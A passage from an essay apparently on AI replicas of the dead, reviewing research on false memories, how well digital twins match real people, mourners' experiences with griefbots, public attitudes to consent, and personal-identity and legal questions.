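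J.V. is the closest human counterpart to a record-based replica, since both rely on other people's accounts and old photographs. A defender of replicas might point out that nobody forbids J.V. to talk about "my life", even though he knows much of it only second-hand.

But J.V. lived that life before he forgot it. Similarly, if Marta had survived with severe amnesia and her husband had told her about the rain, she could truthfully say "it rained at my wedding". The replica's defender needs to show that acquiring the information can give the replica a life it never had, and J.V.'s case doesn't support that.

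A chatbot's reports about itself also deserve less weight than these patients' reports. R.B. had remembered normally for forty-three years and had newer memories to compare with the old, so he could notice that something was missing. He described the loss while it was puzzling him and the recovery months later. The interviews are now in print, and a language model could produce the same complaint by continuing a text in R.B.'s style, but with a different instruction it would say that its memories felt entirely its own.

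### Losing track of where a memory came from

In 1964, George Talland described a patient who, according to Trakas, would recount events from his past and then believe that the interviewer had told him about them. J.V. usually avoided this mistake. Psychologists call it a failure of source monitoring, the ability to work out whether something in one's mind comes from experience, imagination or another person.

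Healthy people also make such mistakes. Marcia Johnson and her colleagues proposed that people judge a memory's source largely from its qualities. Memories of things they perceived tend to contain more detail about sensations and the setting, while memories of things they imagined tend to contain more about the mental work of imagining them. Roache notes that people forget both sorts of detail with time, so an old event and an old daydream become harder to tell apart. People can misjudge the source even before the details fade, because some imagined events are vivid and some memories of real events are faint.

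Roache quotes an example from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who clearly remembered a bomb falling near his family's house during the Second World War. He could see his father with a pump and his brothers with buckets of water, and he would have sworn to it in court. Years later his brother Michael told him that the two of them had been away at the time, and that their older brother David had described the bomb in a dramatic letter. Sacks concluded that he had built the scene from David's words and mistaken it for his own memory.

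Sacks had the feeling that R.B. had lost, but he had not been at the event he remembered. So if an upload of Marta felt certain that it remembered her wedding, that certainty would be weak evidence that it did. Its claim to the memory would still depend on its causal link to the wedding. Having been present is not enough either, since Roger was at the magic show but had to relearn what happened from Lane.

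Researchers have produced false memories like Sacks's on purpose. In *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events and said a relative had supplied them. Three of the events were real. With the relative's help, the researchers had made up the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five. In later interviews, six of the 24 (25%) said they remembered this event at least in part. In *Lost in the mall again* (2023), Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people and judged that 35% had a false memory of the event.

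Many children do get lost, so some participants may have been recalling a real occasion and fitting it to the story. The percentages also depend on how much a person has to "remember" before the researchers count it as a memory. They aren't direct evidence about replicas, since nobody in these studies was talking to one. But the made-up story was convincing partly because it seemed to come from a family member, and a griefbot also speaks as a family member.

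Learning the truth does not always remove the memory. Until her twenties, Trakas had a vivid memory of the tango composer Enrique Discépolo sitting at her parents' dinner table. Her parents had never met him, and he had died decades before she was born. After she accepted this, the scene still felt like part of her own past. She offers this as a counterexample to Fernández's theory. Psychologists call such recollections non-believed memories. Trakas cites a survey of more than 1,500 students in which over 20% reported having one. People rated these memories about as vivid as the ones they still believed, with a similar sense of reliving them. If a company corrects a griefbot's invented story a month later, the mourner may stop believing the story but still seem to remember it.

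### Hearing one's own life from someone else

In at least one case, a reconstruction seems to have disturbed the memories of the person it was based on. Karpus and Strasser describe "Made to Measure", a project by the Berlin-based artist group Laokoon. The artists obtained five years of one person's Google searches, without her name, and used them to reconstruct her life for a film in which an actress played her double. They had learned enough to reach her with a personalised message on Instagram, and invited her to meet the actress.

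The woman found much of the reconstruction strikingly accurate, including how she had felt at particular times. As she listened to the actress perform her life, her own memories became mixed with the performance. Eventually she could no longer tell truth from fiction, and she insisted on stopping.

This was an art project with one participant, and Karpus and Strasser do not say which memories changed or for how long. But the case fits what is known about source monitoring. The actress's version was mostly right, which gave the woman little reason to reject the parts that were wrong. It also covered events she would expect to remember, so she could mistake a detail she didn't recognise for one she had forgotten. The woman in Li and Lan's study who heard a chatbot's story about a scarf on a windy day was in a similar position, although she suspected that the chatbot might have made it up.

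Marta's husband was at the wedding, and the replica's storm could mix with his own fading memories of it. After a year of evening conversations, he may seem to recall thunder over the church. If he then types that he remembers it too, and the company adds his messages to the archive, the next search for the wedding will find a record of the storm.

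## Experiments that compare replicas with the people they copy

While the person is still alive, researchers can put the same questions to the person and the replica and count how often the answers agree. Most of these experiments have covered opinions, personality and choices, and very few have covered events in the person's life.

### The Dennett experiment

In March 2022, a team fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, on 15 books and 269 articles by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. The team then asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as free will, God and whether a robot could have beliefs, and he answered each in a short paragraph. They put the same questions to the model and kept four answers to each, discarding some that were too short but never choosing answers for sounding like him (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023, *Creating a large language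 model of a philosopher*).

Participants saw Dennett's answer mixed in with four from the model and guessed which was his. Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time.

| Group | People | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80% right. Even some of the experts' correct picks relied on a superficial clue, since Dennett called his fellow philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used their surnames. On the question about robots, only five experts picked Dennett's answer, while eleven picked the same one of the model's answers. Dennett later said he wished he had added a sentence to his own answer.

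A search found only 21 runs of six or more words shared by the model's answers and the training texts, mostly stock phrases, so the model was not simply reciting Dennett's books. But it could misrepresent him badly. In one answer, it compared treating animals well to treating a stone well, and the experts rated this close to "not at all like what Dennett might say". In another, it described him as working on a book, *Freedom Evolves*, that would appear the following year. The book had come out in 2003, so the sentence would have been true in 2002, and one expert attributed it to Dennett.

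Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not regard their experiment as a Turing test, in which a judge can question the system at length. They assumed that experts could easily have told the model from Dennett in such a test. They also denied that the model had any of Dennett's opinions about consciousness or God.

Karpus and Strasser report that Dennett consented to the project on the condition that no third party would get access to the model and that it would not be kept after his death. The team deleted it when he died in 2024. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to how well experts would do against a current model.

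### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the group's interview study, tested how closely a model could replicate a person from a two-hour interview. The questions, which ranged from the person's childhood to their views on policing, came from an existing sociology project, so the researchers had not written them to suit the tests that followed.

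After the interview, each participant answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychological experiments. They repeated all of these tasks two weeks later.

The researchers wanted the second round because people are inconsistent. On average, participants repeated their own survey answers only 81.25% of the time, and it would be unreasonable to expect a replica to predict someone better than they predict themselves. The replicas matched the participants' first answers 68.85% of the time. Dividing one figure by the other gives what the researchers call normalised accuracy:

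$$\frac{68.85\%}{81.25\%} \approx 0.85.$$

On the 177 questions, the average participant repeated about 144 answers and the average replica matched about 122. The score of 0.85 measures the replica's accuracy relative to the participant's own consistency. The replica missed about 55 questions, so it was right about 69% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time and scored 0.33 on the same scale. A model given only someone's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14.

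Most of that gain came from the facts in the interview rather than the person's way of talking. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a bulleted summary that removed the speaker's own wording, the replicas still scored 0.83. In the revised version of the study, Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain a direct answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a stranger who read in a transcript that someone is a full-time student could infer that the person probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

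The revised version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, but with the interview alone it matched 69.4% of people's answers, hardly more than before. This may be partly because a two-hour interview can reveal only so much about a person. When the researchers added people's answers to other surveys, agreement rose to 73% in one comparison, against 80% for the participants' own consistency. In the economic games, the model with interviews predicted what people would do with their money no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice.

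### Digital twins of survey respondents

Market researchers often use the term "digital twin" for a replica that answers surveys on someone's behalf. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every such twin as a "lossy representation" because no set of answers captures a whole person. Researchers disagree about how much is lost.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests. The researchers gave each digital twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, which had taken about two and a half hours to collect. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes.

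The study measured accuracy by how far the twin's answer was from the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was one step off out of a possible six, so its accuracy was $1 - 1/6 \approx 0.83$. It also measured correlation, which is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's and 0 if there is no such relationship.

| What the model had to work with | Accuracy | Correlation |
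|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The replicas' accuracy was 0.748, but a model that knew nothing about the person did almost as well. The extra answers improved the correlation more than the accuracy, though a correlation of 0.2 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

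A small example shows how correlation can improve without accuracy improving. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Digital twins given only their demographics might answer 3 and 3, while twins given the full data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point in both cases, but only the second pair of twins gets the order right.

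Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, partly because they compared each participant's answers with the replica's across a whole list of questions. Nearly everyone values honesty more than punctuality, so a model that reflected only people's general preferences could do well on such a list. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether the twins' answers varied from person to person in the same way as the participants' own answers. Their measure is more useful for judging whether a replica resembles Marta in particular.

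The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model given no information about that person than to the person's own. On factual questions, twins tended to give perfect answers where people made mistakes. Marta's replica has a similar fault if it has information about the nearly lost ring, which her husband never mentioned to her.

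Park and colleagues repeated some of these checks in their revised study and got a better result. Replicas built only from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Replicas built from both interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. So a detailed record can produce a replica that is more like the individual than like an average respondent, at least on survey questions.

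The two teams may have reached different results because Peng and colleagues gave their twins new tasks, often very different from anything in the original questionnaires, whereas Park and colleagues could partly predict people's attitudes from other attitudes. The newer model may have helped too, although Peng and colleagues gained little by switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

### How much of the likeness belongs to the individual

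*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, November 2026) helps to separate what twins capture about a person from what they capture about people of that kind. Suchecki and Florès described the background and values of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, to a language model and had it answer 15 questions about attitudes for each person. Its answers correlated only weakly with the person's own, at 0.28 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

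Their explanation starts by splitting a person's answer into two parts:

$$y_i = f(x_i) + e_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the person's profile, $f(x_i)$ is the average answer of real people with that profile, and $e_i$ is the difference between this person's answer and that average. Profiles accounted for 19.2% of the variation in people's answers, so even a perfect estimate of $f(x_i)$ would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.192} \approx 0.44$ with individuals' answers.

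Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the estimated average for the profile. If they contained no information at all about $e_i$, their correlation with the individuals should be about

$$0.59 \times 0.44 \approx 0.26,$$

and the measured figure was 0.28. This calculation is rough because the published figures combine 15 questions, but it suggests that almost all of the resemblance came from what the person had in common with similar people. Suchecki and Florès call this "over-determination", since the profile determines the twin's answers far more than it determines a real person's. Asking the twin again doesn't help much. The variation between repeated runs was only 12% as large as the variation that profiles left unexplained among people.

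Both models in that study are small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might estimate the averages better, but better estimates could not take it past 0.44, because that limit comes from the information in the profiles.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models the earlier answers of people on a Dutch survey panel and tested them on the same people's later answers. The earlier answers helped the models reproduce the spread of opinion in a group but were of limited use for predicting individuals. In personality tests, many people score near the middle, so a model can keep its average error low by guessing the middle for everyone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) therefore checks people with unusually high or low scores separately, and finds convincing signs of individual likeness in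 only a few cases.

These results might underestimate a replica like Marta's. Ten years of private messages contain much that a survey profile leaves out, such as what she found funny and whom she complained about. The closest evidence is the test by Guo and colleagues, in which acquaintances judged replicas of only one volunteer, so it can't show how well the method works for other people.

### How often a replica gets a life wrong

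Systematic tests of autobiographical accuracy are rare. Surveys do not cover details such as the weather at someone's wedding. Users of commercial griefbots have reported invented events, but such reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many statements went unchecked. When Renze audited 366 chatbot-written entries about her own life, she knew of no earlier study that had compared such entries with the records of the person they described.

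The share of false scenes could be anywhere from 5.2%, the share her records contradicted, to 96.7%, the share they did not corroborate. She tested a newer model, which had excerpts from the records, on only 60 scenes, so the 95% confidence interval for its share of unsupported scenes runs from 72% to 91%.

The scenes that passed were mostly well-known facts about her career or stories she had told in public for years. Some false details recurred. Several entries gave her children she does not have, and others made her an ocean sailor or put her in a car crash as an adult. A griefbot that repeats false details like these could easily mislead a mourner, since people tend to trust a story more when they hear it repeatedly, even though the repetition adds no evidence.

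Renze argues that anyone who claims a replica is faithful should specify whether they mean faithful to the person's profile, attitudes or life events. A system could match someone's survey answers and still invent nearly every scene it describes. Her study makes this likely but doesn't demonstrate it, because she did not give the same chatbots a survey. Park and colleagues had detailed life stories from more than a thousand people, but they tested attitudes, traits and choices, not the stories.

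Because well-documented lives are scarce, other researchers use fictional ones. For *CloneMem*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated diaries, social media posts and messages for ten fictional people, covering one to three years each, and asked the kind of questions a close friend might ask. In one setup, a search that returned ten items found at least part of every necessary piece of evidence for only 22% of the questions. The model, GPT-4o-mini, still chose the right answer from a list 88% of the time, almost as often as when the researchers gave it all the evidence. A model can apparently do well on a multiple-choice test with partial evidence and a sense of what is plausible, but a widower questioning a replica of his wife would not give it a list of answers to choose from.

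Hu and colleagues also found that a plain search of the original diaries and messages usually did better than systems that first condensed them into organised memories. Condensing seems to have removed details needed to answer the questions. The researchers used small models that are now old, so a current system would probably do better.

### Two lives behind one profile

A replica also needs to know what the person it copies never did. In *The Situated Identity Test*, He and Yu (2026) imagine two software engineers from Montana with the same age, education, hobbies and personality. One spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia. The other worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. If a language model has only the shared profile and is asked where it found the best matcha when it lived in Japan, it will probably describe a tea shop.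 If it is playing the engineer from Seattle, that memory is fabricated.

He and Yu prove a limit on how well any such system can do. Suppose that $m$ different lives fit the same profile, and that no answer to a particular question is right for more than one of them. The system sees only the profile, so it has the same chance of giving each answer whichever life it is supposed to represent. Its chances of being right about the various lives can then add up to at most 1:

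$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} P(\text{the answer is right for life } k) \le \frac{1}{m}.$$

With two possible lives, the model will be right at most half the time on average. A better model can't exceed this limit without more information about the life.

In a pilot with two pairs of invented lives, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 never told the lives apart when they had only the profile. With access to the recorded histories, they succeeded 87.5% to 100% of the time. The full benchmark is meant to cover 50 invented lives and about 10,000 questions. The pilot is too small to measure how often real replicas fail, but the proof doesn't depend on its results.

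The proof also implies that no replica made from Marta's messages can reliably name the colour of her umbrella, so a replica would do better to say that it doesn't know. In He and Yu's tests, that answer would count as a success, because they measure "appropriate ignorance" as well as knowledge.

Answers about invented lives are much easier to mark. He and Yu can declare their list of an engineer's pets in a given year complete, so any other pet is false, whereas nobody could list everything that happened at Marta's wedding.

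### What a good score measures

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes likeness to a particular person from likeness to human beings in general. The Dennett study measured both, in different groups. The experts judged whether the model could pass for Dennett. Most of the ordinary participants had never heard of him, so their guesses showed only that the model could pass for some philosopher.

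Brunet also proposes a score for a judge who has to say which of two speakers is the original. If $a$ is the proportion of correct judgements, the score is

$$1 - |2a - 1|.$$

A replica scores 1 if a judge can't tell it from the person and so is right only half the time. It scores 0.5 if the judge is right three-quarters of the time, and 0 if the judge is always right. The score depends on the judge and the length of the test as well as on the replica. The same replica might score 1 with a stranger after five minutes and close to 0 with the person's husband after a month.

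If the replica scored 1 even with Marta's husband, he could not distinguish its answers from hers, but the score would not show how the replica produced them. A good biographer who had spent years with Marta's letters might also predict her opinions and imitate her jokes without having lived any part of her life. Her husband could probably fill in a survey for her better than any of the digital twins, even though he doesn't remember her childhood.

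A low score also doesn't show that someone lacks the memories. Park's participants changed nearly a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks, but their childhoods were still their own. If Marta had changed her mind about politics or lost her sense of humour after an illness, a replica made from her old messages might have matched her former self better than she did, but she would still have been the one who remembered the wedding.

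A better test would use a diary that her husband had withheld from the replica. Renze's study comes closest to trying this with a real person's life. Two recent models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, wrote 120 scenes about her without access to her records, and the raters could not corroborate any of them.

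## How mourners and the public take a replica's claims

Few mourners can check a replica against a diary that was withheld from it, so they judge it mostly by whether it sounds like the person they knew. Researchers have begun to interview mourners about how they make this judgment. Other researchers have asked the public whether making a replica without the dead person's consent is acceptable, and whether a perfect copy of someone would still be that person.

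### Speaking as the dead or about them

Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker call a griefbot that speaks as the dead person a "reincarnation" and one that speaks about them a "representation". Manning, Brubaker and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman called Jenny. In the first-person mode, the system says "I love tulips", while in the third-person mode it says that the tulip was Jenny's favourite flower.

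The third-person mode is more modest because it leaves the memory with the person who had it, but it isn't always more truthful. Another of the group's third-person examples, "Jenny wants you to know that she misses you", credits a dead woman with present feelings that no record of her life could support. Marta's replica could also invent the storm in either mode. If it did, "she remembered the storm" would be as unfounded as "I remember the storm", because the mode shows only whose memory it is supposed to be, not whether anyone had it.

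### Trying both modes

Manning and colleagues recruited 16 adults aged 22 to 50 who had lost a relative or friend and were willing to talk to an AI version of that person. Some of the deaths had happened less than a year earlier and others more than twenty years earlier. Each participant described the person's character and way of talking, then chatted with a first-person version and a third-person version for about 20 minutes each. The researchers varied the order so that practice from the first chat would not always favour the same version.

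The sessions took place over Zoom. One researcher stayed on camera. Another, the operator, turned their camera off, pasted each message into ChatGPT, checked the reply and copied it into the chat, usually with only light edits. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds. The participants had met the operator and knew they were talking to a simulation, so any comfort they felt didn't depend on being deceived about that.

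Many participants found the first-person version more immediate. One man said it "felt like I was actually talking with my grandpa". A 32-year-old woman said she was getting "the closure I needed so bad". Another woman, whose grandmother had promised to visit her after death, thanked the chatbot for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. Only her grandmother could have kept that promise, but the chatbot didn't need to claim it had, because the woman made the connection herself.

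The University of Colorado Boulder, where the researchers work, summarised the result as a preference for the first person. The paper does not report how many participants preferred it, and some leaned toward the third person. A woman who had lost her mother preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating". Another found it more like her grandmother, who had also tended to deliver monologues. A third participant was moved only once, by a third-person line about how growing up fast hurts.

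The third-person version also put some people off. It introduced itself as a representative of the dead person, and the man who had enjoyed talking to his grandfather disliked hearing this from "someone I barely even know". Another man found it less scary than the first-person version but "a little inhuman".

Several participants ignored the difference and began calling the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself. One spoke to it as his grandfather and asked what he would say about the path his grandson was on. When the system answered in the third person, the participant did the same, replying, "That sounds like him." Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator.

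Participants' use of "you" is a problem for anyone who hopes that the third person will keep users at a distance. But it doesn't show that they were confused about what the chatbot was. One participant said "you" to it while explaining that they didn't see it as a person. People also say "you" at a graveside, and a chat window encourages this even more, because typing a message normally means writing to someone.

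The participants worried about the effects of longer use, though more often on other people than on themselves. One woman feared that her brother could become addicted to asking a replica why someone had died, since "no answer would ever be enough". These predictions came after a single session, so they don't show how often dependence occurs. An automated system would also reply faster and without anyone checking its output, which could make it more absorbing or more jarring.

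Manning and colleagues conclude that a replica's fit with the participant's relationship to the dead person mattered most. But they sometimes describe those relationships inconsistently. For example, they list the 32-year-old as having lost a grandmother, but elsewhere refer to her mother and her sister. This makes it hard to use the study to compare, say, grieving children with grieving grandchildren.

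### When a wrong detail matters

According to the same study, participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One man's chatbot had his stepfather's background right but opened with a greeting the stepfather would never have used. After that, he said, "I just couldn't get back into it." A woman accepted "mija" from her simulated grandmother and carried on even though she noticed that the other Spanish endearments were wrong. Another participant was struck by a question that could move almost anyone, whoever they had lost: "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?"

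Mourners may still care about the truth. How a stepfather greeted people is a fact about him, and his stepson was well placed to judge it. The participants were less able to judge the replicas' stories because they often asked about things they had forgotten or never known. Someone who asks what his grandfather was like at college can't easily tell if the answer is wrong.

The researchers also compared two ways of speaking, but did not compare accurate replies with inaccurate ones. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026), a news report on the study, adds in its headline that they can do so "even when the bots get the facts wrong". That may well be true, but the study did not measure how many errors, or what kinds, people would tolerate.

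At least one user could not tolerate an invented event. *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’* (Beauchemin, 2026) describes Rebecca Nolan, whose father died when she was 14. Fifteen years later, she used recordings he had made to build a chatbot with his voice, which she says "sounded exactly like him". It described a childhood camping trip, including putting up the tent. Nolan had no memory of the trip and concluded that it had never happened. She got angry with the chatbot and kept telling it to use only the material she had given it.

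The woman in Li and Lan's study who heard the story about the scarf had the same kind of evidence as Nolan, since neither could remember the event. Nolan was sure the chatbot had invented it, while the other woman could not decide. Both reactions are understandable, because a camping trip is harder to forget than a scarf on a windy day, but people do forget large parts of their childhoods.

Nolan now wishes she had never made the replica, mainly because she misses the relationship she had with her father before she built it, rather than because of the camping trip. She used to talk to him in her head and imagine his answers. Since building the chatbot, she has felt that he lives inside a computer instead. If her experience is common, better fact-checking would not prevent this harm, because even a replica that never invented anything could displace the father she used to imagine.

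### Living with a replica for months

Li and Lan's interviews show what people do after the first conversation with a griefbot. The 26 participants, 20 of them women, were 17 to 40 years old and had used their griefbots for one month to two years. Most were mourning a parent or grandparent. Others had lost a boyfriend, a brother or a friend, and one talked to a simulation of a celebrity she had admired. Each interview lasted 40 minutes to an hour.

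These users rarely gave up when a reply was wrong. One woman told her simulated father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." More often, people gently interrupted the conversation. A man whose simulated uncle kept forgetting things decided that this was normal at his uncle's age, and so took a software fault as another resemblance to his uncle.

Some errors had the opposite effect. An illogical answer, or one that contradicted what the user remembered, could suddenly remind them they were talking to software. One man said he was afraid of treating the chatbot as his friend and then being hurt when he remembered it was an AI. Li and Lan suggest that these errors help users keep their distance. More accurate replicas might therefore mislead people less often about particular events but make it easier to forget that they are talking to software.

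Users could also value a reply without believing that the dead person had sent it. One woman felt guilty for having thought, while her grandmother was suffering, that death might be a relief for her. Talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven. "I know it is not real", she said, but it made her feel better.

Several people thought their memories of the dead had changed. A 19-year-old said vague memories of her grandmother had grown stronger. The woman who corrected her simulated father said she was gradually forgetting how stubborn and stern he could be, because she didn't want him to become like that. A man showed his simulated grandfather new photographs of the village and told it about his life since the death. This felt to him like continuing the relationship.

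According to Li and Lan, the chatbot keeps returning to the stories users type in, so users recall those stories more often and pay less attention to everything they left out. Later, the chatbot adds stories of its own, such as the one about the scarf. SmarterArticles connects the scarf case with what Helena Ward calls "mnemonic distortion".

The explanation is plausible, given what psychologists know about false memories, but the interviews are limited evidence for it. Li and Lan describe memories that first grow stronger and more flattering and later blur with the chatbot's inventions, but they interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't observe these changes as they happened. They also planned to ask whether the conversations had subtly influenced the person's actual memories, which may have prompted some people to look for changes. Others might not have noticed that their memories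 had changed, just as Oliver Sacks didn't realize he hadn't seen the bomb.

The study recruited people from online groups that discuss digital mourning and required them to have used a griefbot for at least a month, which excluded anyone who hated it and quit within the first month. A stronger study would ask mourners to write down what they remember before they first use a griefbot, and again some months later. It would also need a comparison group who wrote the same accounts but used no griefbot, since memories of the dead change anyway.

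### Whose biography it becomes

These corrections raise the question of whose life story the replica is telling. Suppose Marta's husband tells her replica that she never called him "darling". If the company saves the correction, the replica will sound more like her, based on his word. After several hundred such changes, he has co-written the account, much as a biographer writes a book about someone else. This may give him some say over what happens to the text, but it doesn't make Marta's childhood part of his life, or any of her life the replica's.

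The accuracy of the portrait depends on why a mourner corrects it. The woman who told her simulated father that he never used to talk that way was reporting something she knew, which should make the portrait more accurate. If she also removed his sternness because she disliked it, the portrait would become less accurate, though it might comfort her more. The software can't distinguish between these two kinds of correction. Marta's sister might restore the temper that Marta's husband had edited out, and neither of them would necessarily be lying.

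Manning and colleagues describe replicas as illusions that users help to sustain. This fits what their participants did, and it suggests that a griefbot's claims are partly the user's. But the user isn't responsible for all of them, because neither Nolan nor the woman with the old photograph had asked for a made-up memory.

### Whether the dead person agreed

Public opinion about replicas depends heavily on what the dead person wanted. In August 2023, 222 adults in the United States read a story about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her with AI from the texts, recordings and images she left. The respondents rated how acceptable this would be "from a societal perspective" on a five-point scale, first without knowing what Catherine would have wanted and then assuming that her parents agreed. Finally, a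 random half learned that Catherine herself had agreed before she died, and the rest that she had objected.

| What respondents knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes were unknown | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Her parents had agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| She had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| She had objected | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Respondents found the idea more acceptable when Catherine's parents had given permission, but her own permission made a much larger difference. Even when she had agreed, a quarter of respondents still found it unacceptable. In Catherine's place, 28% would have agreed and 59% would have refused. If they were her parents, only 17% would have let her friends go ahead.

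The questions behind the first two rows included an instruction to consider "major concerns such as ethics and privacy", which may have lowered approval. The final question had no such instruction, so part of the rise from 27% to 58% may come from the change in wording. The product was a "virtual android", which may sound stranger than a chatbot, and friends rather than a husband or child wanted to use it. But both groups answered the same final question about the same product, so none of this explains the gap between 58% and 3%.

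Companies have also published surveys, though with less detail. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reports one by Willful, a Canadian estate-planning firm, in which 76% of Ontarians would not want their partner turned into a chatbot after death. Only 6% said they would want to keep talking to a digital version of a loved one. TechRadar's *Our mind isn't a dataset* describes a survey of 3,000 people by another company, EduBrain. A third of millennials and a quarter of Generation Z wanted AI to preserve them after death, compared with 10% of Generation X. In Generation Z, 27% said they would want to immortalise their relatives. Some of those relatives would presumably not want this, if they resemble the people who answered questions about Catherine.

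The respondents in the Catherine survey judged whether making a replica was acceptable, not whether its statements were true. If Marta had agreed to a replica, her husband could cite her consent to anyone who accused him of using her voice against her wishes. But her consent would not give the software a memory of the wedding, just as an author's permission does not give an actor a memory of the author's childhood. If she had refused, the replica might wrong her by speaking at all, but its statement that it rained would still be true.

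### Whether people think a copy is the same person

Parfit wrote that he was interested in the standards people actually use to judge who is who. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested one of these standards, the rule that a person can't be in two places at once. In their first experiment, 100 people in the United States read about a man named Derek, who has a teletransporter at home on Earth. Half read that he used it to visit his wife on Venus. The others read that he used it to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars, and that a figure stepped out on each planet at the same moment. In both versions, his house was then empty.

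In the version with one trip, 86% said that Derek had hugged his wife and someone else had hugged his mother. In the version with two trips, 70% said that Derek had hugged them both. The result was weaker when the researchers asked where Derek was and let people tick as many places as they liked, with 56% ticking both Venus and Mars.

Weaver and Turri next tested the brain transplant case that Parfit had used. In their story, surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies grown from his DNA. One body woke up beside his wife and the other beside his mother. Parfit had thought it would be intolerable to deny that these were two people, but 73% of readers said that Derek had hugged both women. In later experiments, the two figures lived apart for up to a week and underwent different bodily changes, and people still tended to say that both were Derek.

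Weaver and Turri's participants were much readier to accept survival by teletransporter than the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey, only 35% of whom favoured it. But the two groups answered different questions. The philosophers chose between survival and death, whereas Weaver and Turri's participants had to say whether a figure whom Derek's wife had just greeted happily was Derek or "someone else". The second story was even more leading, since the wife called the patient "my dear husband". Weaver and Turri also ran an experiment to check whether the result depended on such relationships.

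*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports that none of the factors the researchers varied changed people's judgements about stories of personal identity. It argues that the best explanation is that people have "a very minimal account of what it takes for a person to survive". If so, their agreement that a copy is the same person shows only that the copy meets a low standard. But memory seems to matter in at least some cases. In another experiment, people judged that a man whose brain had been moved to a new body was "still Jim" if his memories had survived, but not if they had been lost. This is some reason to doubt that they would accept a chatbot as Jim.

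Studies like these are the right way to find out how people use the words "same person", or how many users a griefbot would comfort, mislead or offend by saying "I am Marta". They can also count against a philosopher's claim that everybody shares an intuition. But whether the replica remembers the wedding depends on its connection to the wedding, and surveying more people would not change that connection. Similarly, a mourner's feeling that a conversation has resumed does not refute the argument in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* that the relationship has not resumed.

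Even if two copies are both the same person, each can lack memories that the other has. Suppose that both figures are Derek, as most of the participants said. The one on Venus has spent the day with his wife and has no memory of Mars, where the other hugged his mother. If the Derek on Venus said "I remember hugging my mother today", he would be wrong, although by the participants' account Derek did hug her.

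## What courts and statutes allow a replica to claim

Derek's two copies might each deserve legal protection. If both can suffer, torturing either would be wrong, and a court could reasonably stop someone from using the existence of one copy as a reason to destroy the other. But protecting both wouldn't settle which of them owns Derek's house.

A right not to be tortured depends on what a being is like now, above all on whether it can suffer, while ownership depends on past events such as a sale, a gift or a will. A newborn baby, for example, has many rights but usually owns nothing. If Marta's upload turned out to be conscious, it might have a right not to be switched off on a whim, a right to keep what it earned, and perhaps a right to refuse to play Marta for her husband. These rights would not give it her house, marriage, citizenship, debts or guilt.

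AI developers disagree about whether current systems have interests to protect. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that such systems are not conscious.

An upload that wanted Marta's property could argue that it *is* Marta, but it could not then disclaim her debts and legal liabilities. It would owe the rest of her mortgage, and if she had injured a cyclist the day before the scan, the cyclist could sue it.

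### Two copies and one house

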